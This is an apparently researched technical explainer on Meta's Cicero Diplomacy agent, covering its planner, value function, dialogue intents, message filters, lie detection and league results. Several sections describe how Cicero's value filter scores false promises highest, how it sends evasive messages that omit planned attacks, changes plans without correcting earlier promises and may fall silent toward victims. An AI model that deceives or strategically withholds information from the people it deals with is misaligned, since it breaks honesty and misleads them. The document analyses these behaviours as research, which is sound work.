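|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 20% | 2% |
| piKL, λ = 0.1 | 31% | 4% |
| piKL, λ = 0.01 | 99% | 89% |
| Average over Cicero's six λ values | 70% | 52% |

The promise in the message divides the anchor policy's odds of an attack by about 12. This effect far outweighs Germany's interest in attacking when λ is 0.1, but is far smaller than that interest when λ is 0.01.

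Cicero uses six equally likely values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3, each about three times the one before. The 52% forecast in the last row averages over very different types of player. Germany attacks at least 90% of the time despite its promise with the three lowest values, and at most 13% of the time with the three highest.

The planner also adjusts all six λ values to the position. It runs 100 short simulations to measure how much each player's expected score varies, and raises λ when the variation is large. Brown and colleagues had noticed informally that people seem to respond less to a small advantage when the position is uncertain. If the standard deviation of Germany's score is 0.1, the λ values roughly double, and the forecast in the example falls from 52% to about 40%. The forecast therefore depends more on what Germany has said when the position is volatile. On the first turn, the planner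 multiplies every λ by a further factor of ten, because human openings vary widely for reasons that have little to do with expected score.

### Predicting players in pairs

Diplodocus runs DiL-piKL for all seven players at once, which treats everyone's likely plans as common knowledge. In full-press Diplomacy, this would produce bad predictions. Suppose Cicero is playing France and has secretly agreed with England to attack Germany. In a seven-player calculation, France's anchor would already reflect that agreement, so Cicero would predict that Germany will defend Munich, and the attack would look pointless.

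Cicero instead runs DiL-piKL six times, once with each of the other players. To predict Germany's moves, it calculates anchors for both France and Germany from their conversation with each other, the board and the recent orders. It doesn't use the messages between France and England. If France has been friendly to Germany, Cicero assumes that Germany is responding to a France that is probably friendly, so it may predict that Germany will leave Munich open.

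Each run lasts 256 rounds. In every round, the algorithm draws a λ and a set of orders each for France and Germany. The fast network then fills in the other five players' orders given those choices, and the value function scores the resulting position for France and for Germany. piKL forecasts Germany's orders from these scores and Germany's anchor, as usual.

The predicted Germany may still defend itself against the general risk of a French attack, because some of the λ values drawn for France are low, and a France with a low λ attacks a weak neighbor whatever it has said. But Germany doesn't react to the particular plan that France and England have made.

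Meta AI says Cicero predicts both what other players will do and what they think Cicero will do. This goes further than Diplodocus, whose built-in assumption about other players' expectations never changed during a game. Cicero also meets the test for representing beliefs suggested earlier, at least in simple cases, because its forecast for Germany can change when the only difference is in France's messages to Germany and the board stays the same.

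Cicero's designers decided which messages go into each forecast, so Cicero doesn't have to infer that Germany doesn't know about the plot. The method accounts only for what Germany could have learned from talking to Cicero. If England has privately warned Germany about the French attack, Cicero has no access to the warning and may still predict that Germany will leave Munich undefended.

### Coordination that Cicero cannot see

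Another problem with running the pairs separately is that Cicero's six forecasts don't show how the other players' orders fit together. Suppose Cicero is playing Italy. A Russian army in Budapest could move to Serbia or Rumania, and a Turkish army in Bulgaria could support either move. Russia and Turkey have probably agreed on one, but Cicero hasn't seen their messages.

Suppose the separate forecasts give a 60% chance that Russia moves to Serbia and a 70% chance that Turkey supports a move there. If Cicero multiplied these probabilities, it would expect the two orders to match (both happen or neither does) 54% of the time, but two players who are talking to each other will usually match their orders more often than that.

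Cicero corrects for this with the fast network, which learned during training how players' orders tend to go together. The planner samples 1,000 combinations of orders for the other six players from the separate forecasts. It then gives each combination the weight

weight = network's probability for the whole combination / product of its probabilities for each player's orders

A weight above one means that the orders occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose the network assigns equal probabilities to Serbia and Rumania for each player, but a 90% probability to the orders matching. Each matching combination then has a probability of 45%, compared with 25% by chance, so its weight is 1.8. Each mismatch has a probability of 5%, so its weight is 5/25, or 0.2.

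| Russia moves to | Turkey supports a move to | Separate forecasts | Weight | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | Serbia | 42% | 1.8 | 71% |
| Rumania | Rumania | 12% | 1.8 | 20% |
| Rumania | Serbia | 28% | 0.2 | 5% |
| Serbia | Rumania | 18% | 0.2 | 3% |

The orders now match about 91% of the time, and Serbia is still the likelier target, as in the separate forecasts. Statisticians call this technique importance sampling. Cicero needs to sample because 35 candidates for each of six players make about 1.8 billion combinations.

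The correction reflects how players in similar positions usually coordinate. Cicero can't use it to learn what this Russia and this Turkey have said to each other, so it would still fail to predict an unusual agreement between them.

### Why Cicero's own lambda is smaller

Cicero chooses its own orders by comparing its candidates against the 1,000 weighted combinations. It picks the action *a* with the highest value of

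expected score of *a* + λ × log τ(*a*)

where τ(*a*) is the action's probability under Cicero's own anchor, given the conversation, and λ is 0.003. The second term favors orders that a person in Cicero's position would probably give after saying what Cicero has said. With λ at 0.003, an action that is ten times as likely under the anchor gets a bonus worth about 0.7 percentage points of score.

In the border example, guarding is worth 0.15 to France. Leaving is worth 0.20 if Germany keeps the peace and 0.05 if Germany attacks. With a 52% chance of attack, leaving is worth only about 0.12. If France has told Germany that it will pull its army back, so that its anchor gives leaving a probability of 90%, leaving gets a bonus of less than one percentage point. This is too small to offset guarding's advantage of almost three points, so France stays on guard.

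If France used a λ of 0.1 for this choice, the bonus would be 22 points and France would leave, following the conversation even though it expected to lose from the resulting position. If France used 0.003 to predict Germany, it would expect an attack almost regardless of what Germany had said, and would fail to predict the many players who keep promises they could gain by breaking.

Cicero uses one value of λ to model the other players and another to choose its own moves. The value for other players describes how people behave, since they often follow habit or stick to what they discussed even when this hurts their own results. Cicero's own λ sets how much score it will give up to play as a person would. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that using a smaller λ for Cicero lets the dialogue strongly influence its expectations of others, while leaving it free to avoid the most likely human move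 when that move is bad.

Bakhtin and colleagues' Diplodocus paper had described the choice more generally. A low λ for every player approximates an equilibrium among calculating players, while a low λ for the agent and a high one for the others gives a best response to human-like play.

Cicero's λ for itself is 0.003, which is 30 times the 0.0001 that Diplodocus used for itself in most of its tournament play. Diplodocus had no conversations to stay consistent with. When orders have similar expected scores, the larger value makes Cicero favor the ones that fit what it has said. The values Cicero uses for other players average about 0.07, though the lowest, 0.001, is below its own.

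### A truce between England and France

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the planner with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, although both would benefit from stopping. Cicero has just proposed a truce that would let England concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers show how Cicero's plan changes with each of England's three possible replies.

In the first case, England agrees and offers to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. Cicero then predicts an 85% probability that England will withdraw from the Channel to the North Sea. It moves its own fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

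In the second case, England refuses, saying that France has fought it all game and can't be trusted. Cicero now estimates about a 90% chance that England will attack. It sends its fleet against Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast to defend.

England's third possible reply is to accept on the condition that France also moves its armies from Kiel to Munich and from Holland to Belgium. Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because the full proposal would leave it too vulnerable.

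The board is identical in all three cases, so the differences come from the messages. The third reply also shows that the value function limits the messages' effect. An imitation model might well have moved the armies, since people who receive such an offer and seem friendly often accept it. However, the researchers picked this one position to explain the method, so it is weak evidence of how often the planner gets such decisions right.

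Brown and colleagues ran a broader test of whether using other players' messages helps an agent. They placed an agent that never sent messages in simulated games with six imitation agents that did. The agent averaged 13.7% when its planner used the others' messages and 10.8% when the planner ignored them. Each figure has a margin of error of just over one percentage point, so the benefit is likely but not certain.

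In Cicero's games with people, the researchers also compared the orders it played with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken. They counted the times Cicero gave or received support for a move that the supported power then made. Cicero's final orders produced 2.6 such matches per game, compared with about 2.1 for the earlier ones. Its conversations therefore improved its coordination, but not to the level of the human players, who averaged 3.5.

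### Learning the value of positions without simulating talk

All these calculations depend on the value function. Human records alone would not train it well, because they contain only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is a very noisy measure of a position's value halfway through. Meta therefore used self-play again. Simulating conversations in every training game would have taken an enormous amount of computation, so the copies of the agent played without exchanging messages.

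This could have produced a value function that was accurate only for games without conversation. Players who can talk are much better at coordinating against a neighbor, which makes an exposed position more dangerous. To address this, the researchers relied on the fact that people's orders reflect their conversations. They trained an imitation model to predict the orders of all seven players jointly, without seeing any messages, and used it as the anchor for self-play.

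In the Belgium example from the discussion of DORA, France and England can drive out the German army only if one of them attacks and the other supports. Suppose each player attacks in half of all human games and supports in the other half, but they have usually talked first, so their orders fit together 90% of the time. An imitation model that treats the players separately learns only how often each one attacks, so it predicts that half their attempts will succeed. A joint model assigns a probability of 45% to each combination that works and 5% to each that fails. If losing Belgium lowers Germany's score by five percentage points, the expected loss is 2.5 points under the separate model and 4.5 under the joint one.

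Correlated and Shared piKL, or CoShar piKL, applies the piKL formula to whole combinations of orders:

probability of a combination is proportional to τ(combination) × exp(sum of the players' expected scores for their own orders / λ)

The joint anchor τ preserves the correlations between people's orders, while the second factor favors orders that benefit the players who give them. If the players' orders were independent under the anchor, this would be ordinary piKL.

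With 35 candidates for each of seven players, there are about 64 billion combinations, too many for the exact calculation. Brown and colleagues used an approximation called Correlated Best Response. On each turn of a training game, the method samples 100 combinations with λ at 0.03 and moves the policy network slightly toward them, instead of solving the whole turn. The value network learns from the positions that follow. The anchor stays fixed, as it did for Diplodocus. This training also produces the fast network that fills in the other players' orders and corrects the separate forecasts.

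The researchers tested the value function by comparing an agent's scores when it used that function with its scores when it used value functions trained in other ways. In one setting, the agent played against six opponents that imitated people and coordinated their orders. In the other, it played in a pool of agents that used search and chose their orders independently.

| How the value function learned | Score against six coordinating agents | Score among independent agents |
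|---|---|---|
| Imitation, players modeled separately | 45% | 17% |
| Imitation, players modeled jointly | 46% | 15% |
| Diplodocus's self-play method | 47% | 26% |
| Cicero's self-play method | 55% | 22% |

The new method clearly outperformed Diplodocus's when the other players coordinated, but did worse when they did not. A value function that was simply more accurate would probably have done better in both cases. The results fit the explanation that Cicero's value function had learned to predict outcomes for players who coordinate, which helps only when the other players do so.

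### Only the current turn

The value function receives no messages, so it gives the same value to two positions with the same board and recent orders, even if Germany trusts France in one game and has just caught France lying in the other. Conversations affect the planner only through the anchor, which predicts orders for the turn in progress.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of a game. Suppose a misleading message to Germany would gain France two percentage points this year but lose it German help worth three points later. The planner can count the two-point gain, but it can count the later loss only to the extent that it shows up in the position or the orders, because Germany's opinion of France is not an input to the value function. One of the filters on Cicero's messages does estimate how a message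 would change the recipient's orders, but only for the current turn.

According to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Cicero developer Adam Lerer wrote that the team had abandoned deception partly because Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying".

### Lies told to Cicero

Other players can lie to Cicero too, and the planner never labels a message as true or false. It predicts what the sender will do, using the anchor's record of how people behave after such messages and the value function's estimate of what they would gain. In the example, France guards its border because Germany would profit from attacking, without any judgment about whether Germany was lying. (The researchers did use a rough lie detector to clean some of the training data for Cicero's dialogue, but Cicero didn't use it during play.)

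This kind of forecast is enough for choosing orders on a single turn. France needs the same defense whether Germany lied or meant its promise and then changed its mind. The difference matters more for deciding whether to trust Germany next year, which the planner mostly doesn't do.

In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected twelve games in which human players marked whether each message they sent was a lie. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 842 lies among the 17,289 messages in these games, just under 5%. They sorted the lies by keyword and found that 286 mentioned moves, with words such as "support" or "attack". The sorting is crude, since any remaining lie containing "sorry" counted as a false excuse, but it suggests that many lies contain no explicit claim about orders.

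Cicero lacks a lie detector. Wongkamjan and colleagues then built one, called CTRL-D, using Cicero's value function. CTRL-D converts a message into a proposal, which consists of the orders the sender wants from the recipient and the orders the sender promises in return. It then calculates three numbers. For example, Germany might promise peace and ask France to leave the border, with the same scores as in the earlier example.

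- Bait is what France gains by leaving if Germany keeps its promise: 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05.
- Switch is what France loses if it leaves and Germany attacks instead: 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.
- Edge is what a German attack gains from France having left. An attack is worth 0.24 to Germany against an open border and 0.08 against a guarded one, so the edge is 0.16.

All three numbers are positive, which makes the offer suspicious. But they measure only the opportunity for a profitable lie, so they would be the same if Germany were sincere. CTRL-D therefore feeds them and a numerical representation of the message's wording to a small neural network trained on messages that players had marked as honest or not.

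The researchers tested the method on 1,000 other messages from the same games, 80 of which were lies. In the table, precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| CTRL-D, with proposals corrected by people | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, asked directly whether the sender is deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% |
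| Llama, checking messages against predicted orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Earlier detector by Peskov and colleagues | 26.3% | 17.1% |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 were lies. The other was a German promise not to interfere with a Russian move, which Germany kept even though it could have gained by breaking it. When asked directly, the Llama model flagged almost half of all messages, largely because it treated any difference from the orders Cicero predicted as a sign of deceit. It was a small model with 8 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence of what a current language model could do.

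The detector missed 61 lies. In 41 of these cases it found no proposal to evaluate, and none of the 41 was classified as a lie about moves. For example, a false claim to be undecided contains no proposal for the value function to evaluate.

Cicero would still need its forecasts if it had such a detector. Among the 980 messages that CTRL-D did not flag, 6.2% were lies, compared with 8% of the whole sample, so a player who trusted every unflagged message would be only slightly safer than one who trusted every message. When one of the rare flags did appear, the planner could treat it as a reason to put less weight on the sender's words.

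Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran CTRL-D on Meta's much larger collection of games, which includes Cicero's own conversations. It flagged 1.4% of the messages, and human reviewers judged 72.7% of those to be deceptive. Nobody had asked the senders whether they were lying, so the reviewers compared each sender's proposals with their final orders. That comparison can't distinguish a player who sincerely promised peace and then changed plans from one who had intended to attack all along.

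## How Cicero decides what to say

Cicero's planner chooses Cicero's orders and forecasts the other players' orders, while a separate language model writes the messages. Bakhtin and colleagues connected the two by giving the language model an extra input called an intent, which lists planned orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. In an example from Meta AI, Cicero plays France and the intent has England supporting it into Burgundy. The language model might then write, "Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?"

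The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters and learned from internet text, then from the messages in 40,408 human games of Diplomacy. Without intents, it could only write what a person would probably write in the same position, regardless of what Cicero planned to do. It would also have to work out which moves are legal and which are sensible. With intents, the planner works out most of this instead.

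### Intents and intentions

Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the orders its sender and recipient would most likely give, this turn and over the next few, if neither wrote anything more. If England asks Germany to move its army from Munich to Burgundy, and Germany seems willing, the intent includes that move.

Cicero's intent differs from an intention in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something later, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally. For example, France might move to Burgundy with the further intention of taking Munich next year. Cicero's intent lists orders but not the reasons for them, so it cannot include an aim such as making Germany feel safe. It also includes the recipient's orders, which Cicero can propose but not carry out.

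The encyclopedia also discusses the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that an intention involves commitment and is more than a person's strongest desire. Cicero's planner recalculates the intent whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. It gives a small bonus to orders that fit the conversation, but none to a plan simply because Cicero has already adopted it. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that an agent that changes its plans every few seconds isn't really intending anything. Cicero may keep the same plan for a whole turn, but only because the calculation keeps giving the same answer.

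The team considered richer kinds of intent, which would have specified a message's tone, a third player's orders, or which of the planned orders to discuss. These would have been harder to identify in human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to give the dialogue model combinations it had never seen in training. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler intents left Cicero with little control over when to ask questions, reveal information or explain its actions.

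### Labeling 12.9 million messages

The human games contain 12.9 million messages, but nobody had recorded the intent behind any of them. The orders that players eventually gave would have been poor labels. If Germany promised France to stay out of Burgundy and then attacked it, labeling the promise with the attack would teach the dialogue model that players who are about to attack Burgundy promise to stay out. Even an honest message can get the wrong label if the sender changes plans later in the turn.

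Brown and colleagues trained a language model to predict players' orders from the board and their conversations. To label a message, they gave this model the conversation up to that point and added an invented message from each player reading "I've entered those orders." This made the model treat whatever the players had been discussing as agreed. The model used all the sender's conversations so far to predict the sender's orders, but only the messages between the two players to predict the recipient's.

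The action predictor could still have learned from liars that promises of peace often precede attacks. The researchers therefore looked for turns on which somebody had probably lied. They used another dialogue model to estimate how likely each player would be to begin the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn". Each turn's lie score was

lie score = highest total probability of the listed accusations for any sender and recipient

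This method is zero-shot, meaning the model had no training examples marked as lies. The team removed the highest-scoring 5% of turns from the action predictor's training data. The method would miss a lie the victim had no reason to notice, and could remove an honest misunderstanding that led to an angry reply.

The team then used the predictor to label every message, including the lies. Germany's false promise about Burgundy should therefore get a label in which Germany stays out. The dialogue model learns from this to make such a promise when the plan is to stay out, even though the person who wrote it was lying.

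Brown and colleagues tested the labels on 194 messages they had matched with orders by hand. The table shows how often the predicted orders included the ones in the message after each improvement.

| Action predictor | Labels that matched |
|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 77% |
| Starting from a model trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| With the invented agreement messages | 93% |
| Without the turns most likely to involve lies | 97% |

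The last step corrected only about eight labels, which is limited evidence that the lie score helped. The test also can't measure how well the method labels messages that mention no orders, such as "I think we'd make a good team".

The dialogue model may also have learned to be evasive from the labels. Suppose England tells France that it will attack Germany, then asks Germany how things are going with Russia. The predictor's input includes both conversations, so it may label the friendly question with the planned attack. The dialogue model could then learn that people make small talk with players they are about to attack. Brown and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

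### Choosing an intent during play

Cicero's own part of the intent is the set of orders it currently plans to play. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this maximizes Cicero's honesty and ability to coordinate, but risks revealing an attack to the victim. It can also give the dialogue model unfamiliar inputs, because people rarely tell their targets about hostile plans.

To choose the recipient's part, Cicero considers only orders that are at least one tenth as likely as the most likely alternative under each of two models. One is the planner's forecast of what the recipient will do. The other, the imitation intent model, predicts which orders a person would discuss in the next message. From the orders that pass both tests, Cicero picks those that give it the highest expected score if it plays its own planned move.

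Suppose Cicero is playing France and plans to move into Belgium.

| Germany's possible orders | Planner's forecast | Likelihood as a topic | France's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to Denmark | 54% | 40% | 18% |
| Hold everywhere | 33% | 20% | 17% |
| Support France into Belgium | 12% | 34% | **21%** |
| Help France take Munich | 1% | 6% | 26% |

France would benefit most if Germany helped it take Munich, but Cicero gives that a 1% chance, which is below the 5.4% cutoff. Cicero therefore includes German support for France's move into Belgium in the intent, and the dialogue model will probably ask Germany for that support. Germany's move in this intent is a proposal, since Cicero thinks Germany is more likely to move to Denmark. In training, the intent instead described what would probably happen after the message.

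The planner's forecast gives some weight to moves that would benefit Germany, even if Germany hasn't mentioned them. Cicero can therefore suggest a better move than the one Germany had in mind. If no orders pass both tests, Cicero uses the most likely orders according to the imitation intent model.

The planner chooses orders only for the current turn. The imitation intent model fills in both players' orders up to the next movement turn, based on what people usually discuss. If Cicero tells Germany in the spring what it will do in the fall, its planner has not worked out that move and may choose a different one when fall comes.

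In a Reddit Q&A in December 2022, Noam Brown, posting as the team's account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero always gives the dialogue model the action it intends to take. He added that it might withhold details from a player it has decided to attack. However, in the fast games Cicero played against people, the plan behind a message could be slightly out of date. Writing a message took 10 to 30 seconds, and each of the six conversations ran on a separate machine. The machine writing to England restarted its message if England wrote again, but not if Germany did. It could therefore finish a message to England based on a plan that Cicero's conversation with Germany had already changed.

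*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) points out that players can also break a commitment by changing their plans without telling anyone. The paper counts this as deception even if the player didn't mean to deceive, because it affects what the listener believes and does. Cicero's published design includes no step that checks whether a new plan breaks an earlier promise and, if so, sends a correction.

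### How intents change the messages

Bakhtin and colleagues show messages that Cicero wrote as England from the same position with three different intents. Cicero asked France for support when the plan was to convoy an army to Belgium, and offered support when the plan was to help France move into Belgium.

In the remaining case, Cicero, playing England, planned to convoy an army to Norway and move aggressively against Russia in the Barents Sea. It told Germany about both moves. To Russia, it wrote, "Do you have a problem with me putting an army in Nwy?" This message fits the plan but leaves out the Barents Sea move, which Russia would most want to know about. Cicero wrote exactly the same message to Russia when the plan was to help France into Belgium, so Russia couldn't have used it to distinguish between the two plans.

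The team also compared the full dialogue model with two simpler versions. Two team members who were expert players picked 126 positions they found interesting and rated the models' messages for each, without knowing which model had written which message.

| Dialogue model's inputs | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
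| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the words people wrote, so lower is better. Intents improved this prediction three times as much as the board did. They also raised the number of messages consistent with the plan from 105 to 117, but raised the number consistent with the board only from 106 to 110. Models that weren't given the plan still produced quite a few messages consistent with it, probably because many messages fit almost any plan.

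Against six artificial agents that imitated people, however, Cicero averaged higher without intents and filters (35.5%) than with them (32.0%). Brown and colleagues found that the imitation agents responded to the number of messages they received and hardly at all to the contents, and Cicero sent more messages without filters. These games therefore couldn't measure whether intents improved its messages.

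### The filters

Even with intents, the dialogue model makes mistakes. In one test game, Cicero asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later told Italy it was "not a fan" of the move. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game, so a low error rate would still have produced several bad ones. To reduce these errors, the researchers put each candidate message through a series of filters.

| Filter | What it rejects | How often |
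|---|---|---|
| Nonsense classifiers | Factual errors, contradictions and irrelevant replies | 53% of messages |
| Intent correspondence | Messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely | 19% of messages |
| Short-message rule | Very short messages that open a conversation or follow another short one | 10% of messages |
| Repetition rule | Exact repeats within a turn | 4% of messages |
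| Blocklist for invented details | References to things such as other games or the website | 0.8% of messages |
| Value filter | Messages with a bad predicted effect on Cicero's score | Three of eight candidates, in about 15% of cases |

Every row in the table except the last comes from Cicero's games with people. Brown and colleagues set the value filter's thresholds so that it would apply in about 15% of cases. Smaller filters removed offensive language, web addresses and imitations of the website's automatic notices.

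Cicero filtered out nonsense using 16 classifiers trained to tell human messages from damaged ones. The researchers damaged messages by, for example, changing "Paris" to "Picardy" or having a weaker model replace words without seeing the board. They also targeted known weaknesses, such as errors in counting units, using words like "won't" and giving reasons after "because". If any classifier was confident enough that a message was nonsense, Cicero discarded it.

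Cicero's filter for nonsense messages was very strict. It was tuned on 1,448 messages, 24% of which experts had marked as nonsense. The final settings caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all messages, so about two thirds of the rejected messages were sensible. Rejecting a good message does little harm because the dialogue model can write another. Only about 6% of the messages that passed were nonsense. On 362 other messages, the filter caught 83% of the nonsense.

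The intent correspondence filter uses an action predictor to estimate how likely Cicero's planned orders are with and without the new message. If Cicero plans to attack Munich, a promise to stay away makes the attack look less likely, so the filter should reject the message. A question about Russia that doesn't mention the attack may hardly change the estimate and can pass. The filter is therefore better suited to catching contradictions than omissions.

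The researchers calibrated the filter using 1,013 messages from an early version of the agent, 20 of which contradicted their intents. The filter caught 13 of these and rejected about 240 other messages. A Diplomacy expert reviewed its decisions in five games and found that most of the rejected messages weren't clear contradictions. However, the expert found that many were "generic waffle" and that the dialogue was better without them.

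People playing online often talk about their personal lives, earlier games or problems with the website. Cicero's dialogue model learned to do the same but had no true facts to draw on, so it invented details. The researchers read messages from self-play games and listed roughly 100 words and phrases to block, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet". A made-up excuse can still get through if it contains none of them, as happened in one of Cicero's games with people.

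### Predicting what a message will do

The value filter estimates how each candidate message would change the recipient's orders and, in turn, Cicero's score. Cicero adds the message to the conversation, recalculates the anchor policies and runs the planner again for itself and the recipient. It then calculates the expected score of its own planned move against the recipient's new predicted policy.

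Suppose France plans to attack Munich. France's expected score is 0.24 if Germany leaves Munich open and 0.12 if Germany defends it. These are four of the eight candidates:

| Message to Germany | Chance that Germany defends Munich | France's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm moving to Munich this turn." | 90% | 0.132 |
| "What do you think Russia will do?" | 45% | 0.186 |
| "Good luck in Denmark!" | 40% | 0.192 |
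| "I'll stay away from Munich." | 15% | 0.222 |

Cicero applies the filter if the best and worst candidates' scores differ by at least 0.007 or by at least 10%. It then discards the three lowest-scoring candidates and chooses randomly among the rest. If the other four candidates resemble the question about Russia or the remark about Denmark, Cicero will discard the open announcement of the attack.

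The value filter doesn't penalize dishonesty, so it gives the false promise the highest score. The intent correspondence filter is supposed to reject that promise, but it caught only about two thirds of the contradictions in its calibration test. When both filters work, the remaining messages neither announce the attack nor deny it, so Cicero can end up sending evasive messages even though neither filter has a rule that favors evasion.

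The researchers imposed a rule that "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs". A network trained instead to predict Cicero's final score directly from its messages might confuse cause and effect, as the anchor did when Russia thanked England for a convoy that England had never agreed to.

Under the researchers' rule, a message can affect the estimated score only by changing the anchor policies, which in turn change the recipient's predicted orders. The planner also accounts for the recipient's interests, so it should give little weight to a German response that would clearly hurt Germany. Brown and colleagues describe this as only a partial solution, and the anchor policies can still give such a response too much weight.

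This filter is the closest Cicero comes to reasoning about another mind. The planner normally predicts Germany's orders from what the players have already said, but here Cicero predicts what Germany would do if it received a message that Cicero hasn't sent. As in the planner's usual forecasts, Cicero assumes that Germany responds to the range of orders France might give after such a conversation, not to France's actual plan.

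That range of likely French orders serves as Germany's belief about France. The researchers built in this representation, and it captures only a small part of what a person might think after reading a message. For instance, Germany might find France's sudden friendliness suspicious, but the filter can represent that suspicion only if it makes certain orders more or less likely on the current turn.

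The filter also has limited control over what Cicero writes. It removes the worst candidate messages instead of choosing the best, because the researchers wanted to prevent serious mistakes without restricting the dialogue too much. When experts compared accepted and rejected messages and had a preference, they favored the accepted message 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

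### Deciding whether to write at all

A separate model, the message scheduler, decides, for each other player, whether Cicero should write to them. It was trained on the timing of human messages and takes the board and the conversation as input, but not Cicero's intent. The researchers originally meant it to also predict how long Cicero should wait before writing. But the human records didn't show when turns began or ended, and the scheduler often timed messages too close to the deadline or after it. In play, the researchers used only its decision about whether to write. Cicero then sent the message after 15 seconds, or once it had finished planning and writing if that took longer.

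Copying people's timing would have made Cicero too quiet. The top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. The researchers therefore had Cicero try to write to everyone at the start of each turn in the first two years. After that, it tried to write to any player it initially planned to cooperate with, meaning that one would support or convoy the other's units or both would attack the same opponent. This rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of later turns, but it accounted for less than about 16% of the messages sent in those years.

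After the first two years, no rule required Cicero to write to a player it planned to attack. Whether it did depended mainly on the scheduler, which may have learned from human games that people often stop talking to their victims. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* suggests that Cicero may also have gone silent because its filters rejected every candidate message. In neither case would Cicero have calculated that silence would help the attack, because the value filter compares messages only with one another, not with sending nothing.

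## Where Cicero's success came from: tactics, talk, training and design

Between August 19 and October 13, 2022, Cicero played 40 games against people in an online league on webDiplomacy. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. Either good tactics or good negotiation could produce this lead. Later experiments designed to separate the two mostly point to tactics.

### The league

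Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero finished second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. The person ahead of it averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Among the 46 participants who played more than one game, Cicero came fourth. Within the league, it also won an eight-game tournament that ranked 21 participants by the average of their three best games.

Comparing 25.8% with 12.4% makes Cicero's lead look somewhat larger than it was. The shares in each game total 100%, so Cicero's 25.8% leaves the other six players an average of 12.4%. Seven equal players would get 14.3% each, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that. Diplodocus's averages over 50 games had standard errors of about four points, and Cicero's average is probably at least as uncertain. Cicero was clearly better than the average player in the league, but its exact rank is less meaningful.

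The league used a fast format called blitz, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, so games took less than two hours. In an essay published three days after Meta announced Cicero, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis argue that blitz favors computers because it leaves less room for negotiation, and that people may still dominate longer games. A person has to keep up as many as six conversations in those five minutes. Cicero ran each conversation on a separate machine and sent about eight messages per turn.

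Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure also helped hide Cicero's mistakes. They expect formats with longer negotiations to be harder, because players make more detailed plans. The fast pace of blitz also limited Cicero, since the researchers had to simplify some of its planning to keep up.

Bakhtin and colleagues did not tell the players that an AI was in their games. WebDiplomacy informs its users that the site takes part in AI research, but players in the league couldn't see one another's usernames. The researchers wanted to find out whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known AI differently. In their earlier no-press games, several players had tried to identify the agent to attack it. After the league ended, the researchers told all the players about the AI and asked for permission to publish conversations. No player voiced a suspicion of an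 AI in messages during a game, though one did in a chat after a game.

### Games with players who knew

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues tested Cicero against people who knew they would face an AI. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Negotiations lasted ten minutes per turn, and games typically ended after 14 movement turns.

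Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally strong. The final center counts show the difference more clearly. Averaged over the seven powers, Ciceros finished with 6.0 centers and people with 3.3. People did nearly as well as Cicero when playing Italy (3.9 centers against 4.1) but far worse as Austria (1.0 against 7.9). The figures for single powers are based on few games, though. For example, people played England only five times.

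People also faced about four copies of the same agent in a typical game. DORA's results showed how much an agent can benefit from playing among its own copies, and this may also explain some of Cicero's lead.

During each game, players guessed which of the others were AIs. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored these guesses with the F-score, which combines the share of AIs that a player caught with the share of accusations that were correct. The score rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end, out of a maximum of 1. Someone who marked all six opponents as AIs would also have scored about 0.8, because roughly four of the six were Ciceros. The researchers conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero, but in a survey afterwards, only 29% of respondents agreed that they could identify all the AIs.

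There is better evidence that people treated Cicero differently from other people. They marked 273 of their roughly 5,150 messages to Cicero as lies (5.3%), compared with 45 of their 2,276 messages to other people (2.0%). Wongkamjan and colleagues report 3.7% and 0.6% because they divide both counts by the total number of messages people sent. The researchers suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge. If so, concealing that Cicero was an AI in the 2022 league probably reduced the number of lies people told it.

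### Persuasion and broken commitments

To measure persuasion, the researchers needed to know what each player had planned before anyone spoke. They asked people to enter provisional orders at the start of each turn, and for Cicero they used the intents it had calculated. They then compared these plans with the messages and the final orders.

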